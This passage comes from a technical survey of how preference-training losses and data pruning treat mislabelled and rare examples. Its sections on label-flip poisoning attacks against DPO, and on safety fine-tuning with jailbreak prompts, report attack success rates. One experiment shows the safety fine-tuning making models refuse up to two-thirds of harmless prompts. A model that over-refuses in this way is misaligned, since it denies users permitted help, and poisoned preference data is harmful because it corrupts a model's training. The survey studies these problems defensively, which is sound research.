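$$\ell_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

The second term pulls the other way with weight σ(*m*), which equals 1 − σ(−*m*). The net weight is

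$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(-m)\big) = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) instead corrects the loss so that random swaps cancel out on average:

$$\ell_{\text{deb}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To check this, take a pair whose true margin is *m*. With probability 1 − ε the loss is the expression above, and with probability ε it is the same expression with *m* and −*m* exchanged. In the average, the ℓ(−*m*) terms cancel and ℓ(*m*) has the coefficient ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which is 1. The weight of this debiased loss is

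$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(-m)\big)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Neither conservative DPO nor the debiased version suppresses hard pairs. With ε at 0.1, a pair at a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.95 in plain DPO, 0.85 in conservative DPO and 1.08 in the debiased version. Conservative DPO mostly limits the influence of pairs the model already gets right. Its weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.2 and is negative above that, which discourages overconfidence. The debiased loss keeps a positive weight even on pairs the model has thoroughly learned, so it continues to increase their margins.

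### Losses with a ceiling

Other preference losses do silence badly ranked pairs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, start from the fact that some pairs are easier to mislabel than others. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, estimates a separate swap probability ε for each pair and uses the loss

$$\ell_{\text{FA}} = -\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big), \qquad p = \sigma(m)$$

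Conservative DPO averages two losses, whereas this method averages two probabilities and then takes the logarithm. The change looks small, but it gives the loss a ceiling. However badly the model ranks a pair, the loss cannot rise above −log ε, or 2.3 when ε is 0.1. The weight is

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon}\;\sigma(-m)$$

which approaches zero as *p* does, unless ε is exactly zero. If ε is above 0.5, the weight is negative and the model learns the opposite of the label.

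Dr. DPO (2024) multiplies each pair's DPO weight by σ(*m*)<sup>1/*T*</sup>, where *T* is an adjustable temperature, and then rescales the results. This multiplier is the factor *f<sup>q</sup>* from generalized cross-entropy, with *q* = 1/*T* and the preferred answer as the label. *ROPO* (2024) also gives less weight to pairs that look uncertain from the model's own log-likelihoods. Even without added swaps, its win rate beat DPO's by 16.0% on a summarisation dataset, which *ROPO* takes as a sign that the dataset already contained many errors.

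A loss with an upper limit must level off as an example fits worse, so its gradient approaches zero. Absolute error, generalized cross-entropy and flipping-aware DPO all have such a limit, and Dr. DPO's factor has the same effect on individual pairs. Plain, conservative and debiased DPO have no upper limit for badly ranked pairs. Symmetric cross-entropy is also unlimited because it includes some ordinary cross-entropy.

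Suppose a preference dataset contains 990 common pairs with a margin of 2 and 10 rare pairs with a margin of −3, all correctly labelled. The table compares the weights for ε = 0.1 and *T* = 1.

| Loss | Weight of a common pair | Weight of a rare pair | Rare pairs' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.95 | 7.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 0.02 | 0.85 | 31% |
| Debiased DPO | 0.24 | 1.08 | 4.3% |
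| Flipping-aware DPO | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.4% |

Conservative DPO quadruples the rare pairs' share of the total, while Dr. DPO cuts it to about a seventeenth. If the ten pairs had swapped labels instead of being rare, Dr. DPO would be the best choice here and conservative DPO the worst.

Flipping-aware DPO could do better than the table suggests, because it can use a different ε for each pair. Each rare pair would have a weight of 0.78 if its ε were estimated at 1%, but only 0.02 if it were estimated at 40%. Xu and colleagues estimate ε from the lengths of the two answers, their log-probabilities and the model's implicit rewards for them. They train this estimator first, while the language model is still at an early stage. Unfamiliar text has low log-probabilities, and at that stage the implicit rewards may favour the wrong answer on rare topics, so the estimator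 could assign a high ε to a group of rare pairs whose labels are correct.

Xu and colleagues measured how often models ranked held-out pairs correctly. With 40% of the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset swapped, the small model Pythia-1B scored 70.8% with their method, compared with 51.9% for DPO, 53.9% for conservative DPO and 47.7% for debiased DPO. With no added swaps, it scored 73.1% with their method and 68.2% with DPO. Llama 3.1 8B, with 40% swapped, scored 78.9% with their method and 65.0% with DPO. However, the test favoured their method because they selected the pairs to swap using a model of the same form as the estimator, which made the errors unusually predictable.

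### Trimming the most influential pairs

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend against an attacker who deliberately flips preference labels. Before training begins, they choose the pairs whose influence they will limit, without using the loss or the margin.

Their theory covers a simplified model. A fixed function turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, ψ(*x*, *y*), and training adjusts one parameter for each number. Let *v* be the difference between the lists for the preferred and rejected answers. The DPO gradient for a pair is −βσ(−*m*)*v*. If an attacker swaps the answers, the gradient becomes βσ(*m*)*v*, and since σ(*m*) and σ(−*m*) add up to 1, the change is always β*v*. The size of this change is the pair's impact score:

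$$s = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l) \rVert$$

The score is high when the two answers are very different. Swapping them doesn't change the score, so an attacker can't hide a pair that way.

Trim-K removes the *K* pairs with the highest scores, where *K* is the largest number of swaps the developer wants to guard against. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but multiplies the loss of the pair with rank *r* by exp(−(*K* + 1 − *r*)/τ). In the main experiment, *K* was 48,000 and τ was 20,000, so the top pair kept 9% of its influence, the 24,000th kept 30%, and the 48,000th kept nearly all of it.

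Yang and colleagues compare the gradient that their method computes from attacked data with the gradient of plain DPO on clean data. They split the difference into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\nabla F_{\text{def}} - \nabla F}_{\text{clean defence bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\nabla \tilde F_{\text{def}} - \nabla F_{\text{def}}}_{\text{surviving attack bias}}$$

Here *F* is the DPO loss on the clean data, *F*<sub>def</sub> is the defended loss on the same clean data, and the tilde marks the attacked data. The defence causes clean defence bias by removing or weakening valid pairs that would have influenced the model, and this bias remains even if nobody attacks.

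They also prove limits on both parts. Let *N* be the number of pairs, *S* the sum of the *K* highest scores, and δ the highest score that survives the trimming. The clean defence bias is at most (*K*δ + *S*)/*N*, and the surviving attack bias is at most *K*δ/(*N* − *K*). If *N* is 1,000, *K* is 100, the removed scores average 1, and δ is 0.4, the limits are 0.14 and about 0.04. Without any defence, swapping 100 pairs could shift the gradient by at most *S*/*N*, or 0.10. The sum of the two limits is always at least *S*/*N*, so they do not show that trimming is better than doing nothing, which depends on the data and the attack.

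### Results with and without an attack

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers, which a small text-embedding model converted to 384 numbers each. For each attack, Yang and colleagues swapped 30% of the pairs, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how much the trained model's probabilities for 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained with plain DPO on clean data.

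| Method | Random swaps | Swaps of the highest-impact pairs | Targeted swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Debiased DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

On clean data, Trim-K with *K* at 48,000 ended at 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K at 0.007. These values show how much each defence hurts results when there is no attack. Trim-K also ended at 0.018 when the attacker swapped exactly the highest-impact pairs, because it removed every swapped pair and left only the bias that the defence causes on clean data.

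The targeted attack chose swaps that together pushed the model towards an opposite policy. Trim-K removed the 48,000 highest-impact pairs, but these included only 42% of the swapped pairs, so it removed 20,232 swapped pairs and 27,768 correct ones. The share of swapped pairs in the data fell from 30% to 25%, yet the result was worse than with no defence. Adding a penalty for moving far from the reference model reduced the distance to 0.118, but plain DPO with the same penalty reached 0.130, so most of the improvement came from the penalty. On clean data, the penalty itself added 0.069 to the distance.

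Yang and colleagues also compared Trim-K with removing the same number of pairs at random, using the penalty in both cases. Removal by impact score worked better against the two deliberate attacks, but random removal did less harm on clean data and with random swaps. High-impact pairs were therefore more useful than average for training when their labels could be trusted.

Debiased DPO was the best method against random swaps, which its correction assumes, and the worst against the targeted attack. Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO in all three tests. It gives more weight to pairs with low loss, and when many swaps push in the same direction, these can be the swapped pairs. The correct pairs then have high losses, so Dr. DPO reduces their weight. Two methods designed for changes in the data distribution, one of which raises the weight of high-loss pairs, stayed between 0.09 and 0.11 in every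 test, including the one with no attack.

The defences looked less worthwhile against smaller attacks. In a test on 6,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations, a targeted attack that swapped 5% of the pairs moved plain DPO by 0.015, while Trim-K with the penalty was off by 0.039. With 30% swapped, the figures were 0.120 and 0.071. These numbers do not match those in the table because this test compared only two answers per prompt. Yang and colleagues also tried a small neural network, for which impact scores change during training and the proofs no longer hold. Trim-K again helped against a large attack only when combined with the penalty.

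### Effects on refusals

Trim-K and a loss with a ceiling would weaken training on different safety examples. A pair that contrasts a refusal with detailed instructions for a crime has two very different answers, so its impact score may be among the highest in the dataset. A pair of polite answers to a harmless question may have a low score. Trim-K could therefore remove some of the clearest safety pairs, common or rare, while a loss with a ceiling would mainly reduce the influence of pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. This is an inference from the formulas. Yang and colleagues do not report which topics their method removed.

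None of these experiments shows how the losses affect a model's behaviour on rare harmful prompts. The image studies measured classification accuracy. Xu and colleagues report ranking accuracy and win rates, and Yang and colleagues report the distance from a clean model, which they note does not measure answer quality. *Provably Robust DPO* used film-review sentiment and Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, and its main finding is that the debiased loss withstands noisy labels better than plain DPO. A more direct test would swap the labels on some pairs in a set of refusals, leave one rare category of harm correctly labelled, and compare how often models trained with each loss fail on that category.

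## Pruning hard examples

Data pruning deletes part of a training set before the final training run, usually to save computation. A preliminary model scores every example for difficulty, and the developer removes either the easiest or the hardest examples. Most pruning methods for image classifiers remove the easiest, because the model hardly needs them. Some methods for language models remove the hardest, because the model seems unable to learn from them. Removing hard examples is the more obvious threat to rare valid examples, but removing easy ones can also worsen the model's behaviour on rare cases.

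### How the scores work

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several scores on image classifiers. One is the error norm, the distance between a prediction and a perfect prediction, which error norm truncation also uses. Another is the length of an example's gradient, which is the square root of its self-influence. Both need a preliminary run of only about ten passes through the data. A third, the forgetting count, is the number of times the model learns an example and later gets it wrong.

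Dynamic Uncertainty, a fourth method, measures how much the probability of the correct label varies. It computes the variance over a window of consecutive passes, averages this over the whole run, and removes the examples with the lowest averages. Suppose the probability for one image is 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98 in five passes, and for another it is 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02. The variances are 0.00004 and 0.00006. A third image, whose probability moves between 0.2 and 0.7, might have a variance of 0.03. The method would keep the third image and delete both the one the model has learned and the one it never learns.

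For language models, developers can score examples by held-out loss. They train a model on half of the data and measure its loss on each example in the other half, so that the score does not depend on the model having memorised the example.

### Classes that disappeared

Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty gave the best average accuracy, or close to it, for one network on CIFAR-100 and another on ImageNet, but accuracy on the worst classes was very poor. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, an average of 50 images per class, it removed every image from some classes. Vysogorets and colleagues found that it removed more images from the classes that a model trained on all the data already handled badly. Each class makes up 1% of the CIFAR-100 test set, so losing one hardly changes the average accuracy.

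The other scores did less damage. Pruning by error norm, gradient length or forgetting count removed more images from easy classes than from hard ones. Surprisingly, this rarely improved performance on the worst class much compared with training on the full dataset. Vysogorets and colleagues use a small model to explain why.

### An example with two classes

Suppose each input is a single number. Inputs from the first class follow a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and inputs from the second follow one centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The two classes are equally common. A classifier picks a threshold *t* and assigns everything above it to the second class. The error rates are

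$$R_1(t) = \Phi\Big(\frac{-1-t}{0.5}\Big), \qquad R_2(t) = \Phi(t-1)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*.

| Threshold | Error, first class | Error, second class | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 (lowest average) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.45% |
| −0.33 (lowest worst-class error) | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The second threshold lowers the worst class's error by 3 points but raises the average error by about 0.7. Ordinary training minimises average error, so it leads to the first threshold.

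Changing the mix of training data moves the threshold. The average error is lowest when the threshold is where the two curves cross after each is multiplied by its class's share of the data. At −0.33 the first curve is twice as high as the second, so the weighted curves cross there if the second class has twice as many examples. To put the threshold at −0.33, a developer who starts with 200 examples of each class and wants to keep 200 in total would keep about 67 of the first and 133 of the second.

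This works only if the deletions within each class are random. Vysogorets and colleagues also tried deleting the examples closest to the centre of their class, which a common pruning method treats as the easiest. This removed more of the first class, whose examples are more tightly packed, but the threshold stayed near −0.17 because the examples around it, which determine its position, all remained. When they instead deleted the same number from each class at random, the worst class improved.

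### Quotas for each class

DRoP, the method they built on this result, gives each class a quota and deletes at random within it. The preliminary model is first tested on held-out images. If its accuracy on class *k* is *r<sub>k</sub>* and the developer wants to keep a share *d* of all the data, the share of class *k* to keep is

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\,(1-r_k)$$

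where *N<sub>k</sub>* is the size of the class and *N* the size of the dataset. Take two classes of 1,000 images with accuracies of 90% and 60%. To keep half of the data, DRoP keeps 20% of the first class and 80% of the second. To keep three quarters, the formula would ask for 120% of the second class, so DRoP keeps all 1,000 of its images and gives the remaining 500 places to the first.

Removing half of CIFAR-100 in this way raised accuracy on the worst class to 45.4%, from 35.8% with the full dataset. Average accuracy fell by a little under 6%, and random pruning without quotas had slightly higher average accuracy than DRoP. DRoP also raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background in Waterbirds, a set of photos in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of forest.

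A developer could set quotas for categories of harmful request in the same way, using the model's failure rate in each category. But if a category has only ten held-out examples, one extra mistake changes the measured failure rate by ten percentage points and could double the quota. And if the model does badly in a category because many of the training answers in that category are wrong, the quota would preserve those wrong answers. Neither problem matters much on CIFAR-100, where every class has the same number of images and few labels are wrong.

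### Keeping the easy half of preference data

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for deleting hard examples from a language model's training data. Their method, Selective DPO, ranks preference pairs by held-out DPO loss. They split the data into random halves three times and average the three losses this gives each pair. They then train the final model on the pairs with the lowest averages, from easy to hard.

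The researchers first checked that difficulty is a stable property. In ten runs with each of four models, they recorded the training step after which the model reliably ranked each of 300 test pairs correctly. The order in which the models learned the pairs was much the same across runs and models, and held-out loss predicted it with a correlation of about 0.93.

Selective DPO trained on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs that a language model had rated. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to 805 everyday prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The share of comparisons won rose from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9% with Selective DPO for Mistral 7B, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama 3 8B. The paper's headline gain of 9 to 16% comes from these results. Some of the gain may reflect Selective DPO's tendency to produce longer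 answers. Corrected for length, the gains were 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 points for Llama.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the hard pairs were simply mislabelled. On Argilla-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset, they swapped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help. This rules out nearly all of those labels being wrong, but not a minority. If 30% had been wrong, swapping them all would have left 70% wrong. In a more informative check, they used a separate reward model, a model trained to score answers, to find and correct suspect labels in UltraFeedback, which raised the win rate by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Conservative DPO with ε at 0.4 made little difference either.

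They conclude that the hard pairs are mostly beyond the model's ability. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on different shares of Argilla-7k, starting with the easiest pairs. The win rate was highest with 64% of the data for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. So about a sixth of the data helped the largest model and harmed the smallest. A developer who chose the cut-off on a small model to save money, then used it for a large one, would throw away examples that the large model could have learned.

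The printed examples suggest that the harder pairs include both mislabelled examples and correctly labelled but difficult ones. In the three easiest pairs, a short, correct answer is preferred to a rambling one full of giggles. Around the 60th percentile, where the 3-billion-parameter model stops benefiting, the labels are right but the tasks are harder, such as adding two large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. At least two of the three hardest pairs look mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks only for punctuation, but the preferred answer adds a long description of a ferry route. A cut-off at 50% removes the difficult but correctly labelled pairs along with those that seem mislabelled.

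### What Selective DPO did not measure

Gao and colleagues did not test how their models respond to harmful requests, and they report no percentile or worst-group results. Their three main benchmarks all measure the quality of ordinary conversation. They also ran six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Another of the six, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems, a kind of task common among the hard pairs.

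| Model | Six-test average, DPO | Six-test average, Selective DPO | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.5 | 58.4 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5 | 74.0 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.2 | 64.8 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.2 | 67.5 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

All four models did worse at mathematics than with ordinary DPO, though Qwen's average across the six tests still rose. Mistral's mathematics score fell by more than half, while its win rate in conversation more than doubled. Gao and colleagues say Mistral's score fell because the pruned data contained little mathematics and because the model often gave the right answer in a chatty style that the automatic marker could not parse. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the score recovered to 28.6, still slightly below its score with DPO.

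This is the study's closest equivalent to a tail measurement. It does not concern safety, but it shows how quickly a skill can suffer when its examples fall just beyond the cut-off. Nobody would have noticed the loss from the AlpacaEval score. If the hard pairs had included most of the refusals in some specialised field, those refusals could have suffered in the same way.

### Keeping the hardest tenth instead

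Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the opposite. They score each pair by its margin in the DPO loss, using a model that has already had preference training elsewhere. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, which are also the pairs with the highest DPO loss for that model.

They argue that a model learns the most from pairs with small margins, because DPO gives these pairs more weight. They limit this argument to positive margins, because a negative margin may mean someone has swapped the answers. But their ranking puts the most negative margins first, so any swapped pairs would be among the first they keep.

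In one set of experiments, they trained reward models and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Unlike Selective DPO's tests, RewardBench has a safety category. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Dataset | Safety: all data | Safety: random 10% | Safety: hardest 10% | Reasoning: all data | Reasoning: random 10% | Reasoning: hardest 10% |
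|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 79.1 | 77.0 | 80.6 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| Skywork | 80.1 | 77.8 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 63.4 | 61.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2 | 73.8 | 76.3 | 70.6 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| RLHFlow | 80.8 | 79.1 | 82.2 | 77.2 | 75.6 | 69.9 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the pairs always scored higher on safety than training on the full dataset, but lower on reasoning. The large drop in reasoning on Skywork came mostly from having less data, since a random tenth did almost as badly. The choice of pairs mattered more on RLHFlow, where reasoning fell 7.4 points with the hardest tenth and only 1.7 with a random tenth.

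The safety gain also depended on how much data was kept. On SHP, a set of human preferences, keeping 5% of the data instead of 10% lowered the safety score from 80.6% to 61.8%. The scores are averages for a model that judges answers, so they do not show how often a language model trained with that judge would give a harmful answer, or in which rare cases.

Qi and colleagues also trained a language model directly with DPO. When trained on the hardest tenth of UltraFeedback, the model won 19.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 16.8% when trained on the full dataset. Training on a random tenth gave a win rate of 17.5%, so at least some of the gain may come from shorter training. Selective DPO gave only 15.7%, but Qi and colleagues restricted it to a tenth of the data, whereas its developers had kept half.

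### Near-ties

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler score. When a preference dataset is made, a language model usually rates both answers, and the score is the difference between the two ratings. A small difference means the answers are about equally good. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than one point.

Researchers trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs at a time, and pairs with small differences between the two answers gave the worst results. They think the cause is likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of both answers. DPO only has to widen the gap between the two probabilities, and when the answers are nearly the same, lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other.

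Pang and colleagues keep the close pairs but change how the model learns from them. They train with DPO on the pairs that differ clearly, then use supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. Fine-tuning cannot lower the preferred answer's probability the way DPO can, because its loss falls only when that probability rises. With a correction for length, the model won 14.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 9.4% for DPO and 8.9% for Selective DPO, but it did worse than both on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. The method also failed when they treated half of the pairs as close, so the result supports keeping a small number of close pairs rather than all of them.

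The mathematics results are the most relevant to pruning. On GSM8K, Mistral scored 38.5 before preference training, 30.5 after DPO, 28.5 after Selective DPO and 38.5 after Pang and colleagues' method. Keeping the difficult pairs and using a loss suited to them seems to have preserved mathematical ability that the other two methods damaged.

Pang and colleagues did not test safety either. They cite *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that removing difficult pairs can make DPO worse on trustworthiness tasks. That study mainly compares DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that trains a language model against a separate reward model. Some of its experiments use SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels each pair for both helpfulness and safety. The study is weak evidence for a general claim about pruning hard examples,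 but its theory gives a reason to worry about missing pairs.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The dataset contains one pair, which prefers the first answer to the second. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two answers, so a model that gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0 reaches the lowest possible loss, even if it gives the remaining 0.9 to the third answer. PPO would not do this, because it penalises the model for moving away from the reference on the answers it produces. Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but the problem also appeared in a small simulation, where DPO raised the probability of an answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

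Xu and colleagues trace the problem to preference data that covers too few answers. Pruning could make that coverage even narrower. If a developer deletes every pair about one rare kind of request, the DPO loss no longer directly controls how the model answers such requests. Its answers then depend on what it learned from other pairs and from earlier stages of training.

### How all of these results can hold

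The disagreement is partly about what "hard" means. A Filipino translation pair with ratings of 9 and 2 is easy by Pang and colleagues' score, because one answer is clearly better. A model that is weak in Filipino may still rank the two wrongly, which makes the pair hard by Selective DPO's score. Two good English answers with ratings of 8 and 8.5 are hard by Pang and colleagues' score, regardless of the model's ability. The two scores still agree on many pairs, since Pang and colleagues found that pairs with larger rating differences tended to have lower held-out losses.

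That does not resolve the conflict between Selective DPO and Qi and colleagues, whose scores come from nearly the same formula. The two studies used different starting models, and Qi and colleagues' scoring model was trained on other data. They also kept different shares of the data, and the easiest half and the hardest tenth could both beat the full dataset if the full run is too long or badly tuned. The good results from random tenths support this possibility. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the explanation remains uncertain.

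The effect also depends on model size, as the three Qwen models show, and on the choice of test. Deleting hard pairs improved results on conversation but worsened them on mathematics. Keeping only hard pairs improved the ranking of safety answers but worsened the ranking of reasoning answers. A developer who saw only one of these tests could have been convinced of either policy, depending on which test it was.

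### Hard jailbreaks as training data

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, directly tested how prompt difficulty affects safety fine-tuning. They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, and sampled 64 answers to each from Llama 3 8B. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful, and a prompt's difficulty was the share of its answers judged harmful. They then fine-tuned the model on either the harder half of the usable prompts or a random half, using one of the model's own safe answers as the target for each prompt.

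Training on jailbreaks alone made the model refuse almost anything that looked like one. The training data therefore alternated jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts in the same style. The table shows results on WildJailbreak's test prompts for the 8B model and a smaller 3B model.

| Training prompts | 8B: attack success | 8B: harmless prompts refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: harmless prompts refused |
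|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Hard prompts reduced successful attacks by about 3 points more than random ones, but also raised refusals of harmless prompts by 14 to 19 points more. The model may have become better at recognising harm or just more likely to refuse anything suspicious, and the experiment cannot fully distinguish between these explanations. Gupta and colleagues describe choosing hard prompts as a trade-off rather than an improvement.

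This does not contradict Selective DPO. Although the prompts were hard, the target answers were not hard to learn, because the model had already produced each of them at least once in 64 attempts. A refusal that the model would almost never write could have been as hard to learn as Gao and colleagues' hardest pairs.

The procedure also leaves out prompts at both extremes. The model gave a harmful answer all 64 times to five of the 5,000 prompts. Gupta and colleagues dropped these five, which the model handled worst, because they had no safe answer to train on. They suggest that a safer model could write answers for such prompts. They also dropped 2,607 prompts that produced no harmful answer in 64 attempts. Some of these may still have been unsafe, since a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% has a 53% chance of producing no harmful answer in 64 attempts.

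### Seven hundred examples in place of 40,000

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, cut safety data much further. They studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from a model's internal state whether the model would refuse. In models with poor safety, the predicted chance of refusal was often high throughout the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

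Their selection method scores each example by the size of this drop. If the probe gives 0.9 during the reasoning and 0.2 at the end, the example scores 0.7. They kept the 700 examples with the largest drops from 40,000 safety examples in WildJailbreak's training set, and used them to fine-tune two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The figures are attack success rates.

| Safety examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
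|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| About 5,600 chosen by a judge model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Yin and colleagues call the safety gains from 700 examples comparable to those from all 40,000, but models trained on the 700 failed two to six times as often. Training on the smaller set did prevent most of the attacks that had worked before, and the models kept slightly more of their general reasoning ability. The main comparison did not include a random set of 700, so it does not show how much the selection contributed.

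Even if the averages matched exactly, the rare cases would remain untested. The 7B model failed on 6% of WildJailbreak prompts instead of 1%. Those five percentage points could come from a slightly higher failure rate everywhere, or from complete failure on one kind of request that makes up 5% of the test. Yin and colleagues do not break the results down by language or type of harm. They also do not report how often the models refused harmless requests, which was the main drawback in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

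A set of 700 is too small to cover many rare kinds of request. If one kind makes up 40 of the 40,000 examples, a random choice of 700 would miss all 40 about half the time. Selecting by the size of the drop could miss them more often, because it favours requests that the model recognises as harmful and then answers anyway. If the model does not recognise a request as harmful, perhaps because it handles the language poorly, the probe might give 0.2 during the reasoning and 0.1 at the end. The drop is only 0.1, so the method would probably discard the example, although the model has more to learn from it. This follows from how the score works, but Yin and colleagues did not test it. One test would be to train one model on the 700 examples and another on all 40,000, then compare them on harmful requests that the probe scored low in the original model.

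## Training methods that give weight to the worst cases

Developers worried about rare failures can give the worst-handled examples more weight in training, which is the opposite of trimming. The simplest method minimises the highest loss in the training set instead of the average. Others minimise the loss of the worst group or the worst 5% of examples, or limit how many examples may get worse. These methods can protect rare valid examples, but they give corrupted examples the same extra influence.

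### From the single worst example to the worst fraction

Let ℓ<sub>i</sub>(θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on example *i*. Maximum-loss training minimises

$$L_{\max}(\theta) = \max_{i}\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

An average loss of 0.1 allows one training example in a hundred to have a loss of 10, while a maximum loss of 0.1 means that no training example has a loss above 0.1.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, adapt ordinary training to minimise the maximum loss by changing how often the model sees each example. Half of the draws are uniformly random, and the other half favour examples on which the model has recently had high losses. They tested this on face detection, using only images that a preliminary network had labelled correctly, so that a network of the same kind could fit every example. Their method reached a test error of 0.14% after 27 passes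 through the data, while ordinary training was still at 0.35% after 14,000. They explain that once a model gets only 0.13% of the training images wrong, it can still learn much from only about one image in 770, and random sampling seldom picks those images.

A few rare examples can be enough to expose a wrong rule. A face detector can learn from typical photos that faces are oval and have eyes, a nose and a mouth, but these photos may not show which of those features a face must have. A picture of a watermelon with eye-like marks helps the detector learn this. If every wrong rule that fits the typical photos fails on at least an eighth of the rare ones, 35 rare photos will expose any particular wrong rule 99% of the time. But the model benefits only if training makes it fit those 35 photos, which hardly affect the average loss in a large dataset.

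Group distributionally robust optimization applies the same idea to groups, such as languages or categories of harm. It minimises the average loss of the worst group:

$$L_{\text{group}}(\theta) = \max_{g}\, \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of examples in group *g*. A common algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it whenever that group's loss is high. This limits the average loss in every group the developer has listed, but a rare kind of request inside a large group can still get lost in that group's average. A large model may also fit every training example almost perfectly. All the group losses are then close to zero, so the objective hardly distinguishes between groups, even if the model does much worse on new examples from one of them.

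CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of cases, needs no groups. For *n* losses it equals

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{w}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i, \qquad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

The highest value comes from giving the worst examples the largest permitted weight, 1/α, and the rest nothing. With α = 1 every weight is 1 and the result is the ordinary average. With α = 1/*n*, all the weight goes to one example and the result is the maximum loss. CVaR also has a form that needs no sorting:

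$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0)\Big\}$$

Here η is a threshold that training can adjust along with the model, and only examples with losses above it contribute a gradient.

### Limiting how many examples get worse

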